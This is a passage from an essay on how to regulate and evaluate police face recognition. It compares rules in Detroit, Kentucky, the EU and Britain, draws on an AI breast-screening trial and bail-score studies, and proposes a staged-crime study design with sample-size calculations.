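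Two of Detroit's lineup rules are harder to defend. They tell officers to avoid fillers who are look-alikes of the suspect or who come from a face search. The rules are meant to give the witness a fair chance of recognising the culprit, but in the earlier model such fillers roughly halved the risk to an innocent look-alike. This matters less because of the rule requiring other evidence before a lineup.

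Detroit also requires officers to show photographs one at a time, and the settlement bars the city from proposing a change to that rule for four years. A court order can stop police from weakening a reform, but it can also keep in place a practice, like this one, that evidence has begun to undermine.

Detroit's settlement comes closer to measuring errors than most policies do. The city agreed to audit every arrest and warrant that followed a face recognition lead between February 2017 and August 2023, to check for independent evidence, and to tell prosecutors where it found none. The police must also report each week how many searches they ran and how many produced a lead. But neither the audit nor the weekly report has to record how many leads pointed to the wrong person. That number would let the city's commissioners estimate an error rate.

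### Accuracy floors and second reviewers

Some rules instead set requirements for the software or its reviewers. The Kentucky Justice and Public Safety Cabinet's model policy allows only algorithms that NIST has evaluated and requires a minimum accuracy for every demographic group, but it leaves the percentage blank for each department to fill in. The provision also doesn't specify whether accuracy means few missed culprits or few false matches, or which photographs, database size and threshold apply. Software that finds 98% of people in mugshots can find fewer in kiosk pictures, so a department that required 98% could pass or fail the same product depending on the test it chose.

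Under Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, nobody may act on a match from a remote identification system until at least two people with the necessary competence and training have each confirmed it. Member states may drop this rule for police, border and asylum work if it is disproportionate under their law. This is a large exception because police are among the main users. Under Article 26, police may not base a decision that harms someone legally on a match alone. For searches of recorded footage, they also need approval from a judge or an independent authority within 48 hours, unless they are making a first identification of a suspect from facts directly linked to the crime.

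The EU AI Act's ban on most live face recognition by police in public places has applied since February 2025. The rules for other searches were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest.

British courts have come closer to requiring police to test the software. In the *Bridges* case (2020), the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had used live cameras unlawfully. The rules gave officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. The force had also never checked, itself or through anyone independent, whether the software was biased by race or sex. The duty to check for bias is one reason the National Physical Laboratory's tests matter, but that duty comes from general equality law and sets no limit on the errors a force may accept. When the Home Office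 opened a consultation on a dedicated law in December 2025, no statute dealt specifically with police face recognition.

The Woodruff arrest shows how differently these rules would work in practice.

| Rule | Main requirement | Compares software with people? | Would it have prevented the Woodruff arrest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky ruling | No arrest on an uncorroborated match | No | No, because a witness had also picked her |
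| Kentucky's model policy | Minimum accuracy on NIST's tests for each group | No | Probably not, because the probe was much worse than a mugshot |
| EU AI Act | Two people confirm each match | No | Probably not, because three people had approved the match |
| Detroit's directives | Other evidence before a lineup and before an arrest | No | Probably, if officers had followed them |

The EU row is somewhat uncertain because the record does not show whether the examiner, the analyst and the manager in Detroit judged the faces separately. Three people who review the same answer in turn provide a weaker check than three who each start from the candidate list. The Act requires separate confirmation, but a second reviewer can easily meet that requirement on paper while knowing which face a colleague chose.

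### A human benchmark for cars

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a human benchmark for self-driving cars. The government must write safety principles aimed at making authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and making the roads safer than they would be without the vehicles.

"Careful and competent" excludes drunk, tired and reckless drivers, who worsen the average driver's record. The equivalent in policing would be a well-run lineup, rather than the showups with handcuffed suspects that many US agencies still allow. Britain's code of practice for police already describes such a lineup, including how many fillers to use and how to run the procedure. A regulator could require face recognition to be "at least as accurate as an identification that follows the code".

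The goal of improving overall safety matters even more for face recognition than for self-driving cars. A self-driving car could drive better than a careful human and still make roads more dangerous if it led to far more driving. A law based only on comparing face recognition software with a careful witness would likewise leave out the harm from extra searches and look-alikes.

The analogy fails in one respect, because there is no equivalent of a driving test to screen out incompetent witnesses, and police cannot replace the only person who saw a robbery.

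### Breast screening

The best model for a comparison is a Swedish medical trial of about 106,000 women, whose full results Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in January 2026. The researchers randomly assigned each woman to one of two procedures. In the standard one, two radiologists read each scan without AI. In the other, software scored the scans and sent most to one radiologist and the riskiest to two.

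| | Two radiologists | AI-supported reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected at screening | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Cancers missed at screening | 26.2% | 19.5% |

The AI-supported procedure missed about a quarter fewer cases, with no more false alarms. The researchers compared it with a careful baseline of two radiologists. They tested it as radiologists would use it, including any tendency to defer to the software. A test of the software alone would not have shown how radiologists respond to its advice.

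They also counted the cancers found when women developed symptoms before their next screening appointment, which is how many missed cancers are discovered. These cancers were 12% less common in the AI group, a difference small enough to be due to chance. This count is a useful check on the headline figures, because detecting a slow cancer that would never have caused harm also counts as a success in screening.

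When a witness fails to recognise the culprit, police usually have no later chance to discover the error, as doctors may when a disease they missed is diagnosed years afterwards.

### Bail decisions

Researchers who study bail have faced the same problem of missing answers. Judges in many US courts see a score that estimates whether a defendant will miss court or commit a crime if released. Researchers who compare these scores with judges' decisions know the outcomes only for defendants who were released, because nobody can observe what the jailed defendants would have done.

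*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared an algorithm with judges in New York City, even though outcomes were known only for defendants who had been released. Some judges release more people than others, and defendants reach judges more or less at random. The study therefore started with the defendants whom lenient judges had released, used the algorithm to choose which of them to jail until it matched the jailing rate of stricter judges, and compared the results. The algorithm could have cut failures such as missed court dates by up to 25% at the same jailing rate, or jailing by up to 42% with no more failures.

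A field trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, had less encouraging results. Researchers randomly chose the cases in which the judge would see a risk score. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analysed the trial in *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* and found that the score did not significantly improve the judge's decisions, and that following the score alone would generally have done worse than the judge. This does not contradict the New York simulation, which used a different tool in a different place. But a regulator who had seen only the simulation would have expected too much in Wisconsin, much as one who had seen only FaceNet's results on ready-made lineups would expect too much of a police search.

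### Designing a fair comparison for police

A regulator could combine these methods, but would first need to give both procedures the same cases. Volunteers could act out thefts in front of ordinary shop cameras and unsuspecting bystanders, so that researchers would know who every culprit was. Police would try to identify each one by a lineup alone, by a face recognition search followed by a lineup, and by a search followed by other evidence. The comparison would apply only to crimes with both a usable picture and a witness.

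Footage from real shop cameras matters because high-quality probe images would overstate the software's accuracy in practice. The bystanders would see the crime directly, unlike the witnesses in the six-video experiment, who watched it on video.

The staff should also be representative, because reviewers chosen by the vendor or by a chief who wants a good result would do better than the officers who handle searches on a busy night. The researchers could hide the staged cases among real ones, as with the test pictures suggested earlier. They could also test good and bad lineup practice as separate groups, so that a regulator could compare the software with good practice.

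The test should include some culprits who are in the gallery and some who are not. No one knows the right proportion, so researchers should report separately how often each procedure finds a culprit who is in the gallery and how often it leads to an innocent person when the culprit is missing. Any police force could then apply its own base rate with Bayes' rule. The gallery must be about as large as the one police use, because a small one would contain fewer innocent people who look like the culprit.

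The study also has to be large enough to detect differences between groups. Suppose one procedure wrongly identifies an innocent suspect in a share *f*<sub>1</sub> of culprit-absent cases and the other in a share *f*<sub>2</sub>. For a standard one-sided test with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the number of cases needed for each procedure is about:

$$n \approx \frac{(1.645+0.842)^2\,\big[f_1(1-f_1)+f_2(1-f_2)\big]}{(f_1-f_2)^2}$$

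| Wrongful identifications, procedure 1 | Procedure 2 | Culprit-absent cases needed for each procedure |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 4% | About 430 |
| 8% | 18% | About 140 |
| 8% | 33% | About 30 |

To show that software halves the witnesses' 8% error rate in each of four racial groups, researchers would need about 1,700 culprit-absent cases per procedure. That is too many for one city but manageable for a country like Britain, where police run about 25,000 searches a month.

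The last row is more encouraging. Much of the earlier comparison depends on the illustrative 33%, and if that figure is right, a few dozen lineups of each kind would be enough to show the look-alike effect. The researchers would need a different culprit for nearly every lineup, since a handful of unusual faces could otherwise decide the result, but the experiment would still be small and cheap.

Staged crimes can't show how detectives treat a real lead, so a police force also needs the log of real searches described earlier, kept for years. Detroit's directive requires keeping its audit trail for only a year, but the wrongful arrest of Kimberlee Williams became public almost five years after it happened.

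The New York method would help with leads that police never pursue. Suppose a police force randomly assigns 1,000 searches to a strict reviewer and 1,000 to a lenient one. The strict reviewer passes on 250 people, of whom detectives clear 40. The lenient reviewer passes on 400, of whom detectives clear 120. Because random assignment gave the two reviewers similar searches, the lenient reviewer's 150 extra leads included about 80 innocent people and at most 70 culprits. A regulator could decide whether finding up to 70 more culprits justifies investigating about 80 more innocent people, and set the reviewers' standard to match.

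Police could also run a randomised trial on real cases using existing practices. Some detectives search with face recognition software first and then hold a lineup, while others use the software to check a suspect they already have. Both practices are lawful in many places. A force could assign cases to the two methods at random, require independent evidence before any arrest, and compare how many people it cleared and how many culprits it charged under each method. Requiring independent evidence, such as phone records or DNA, would protect innocent people in the trial and help researchers, because such evidence is often the only way to find out which identifications were wrong.
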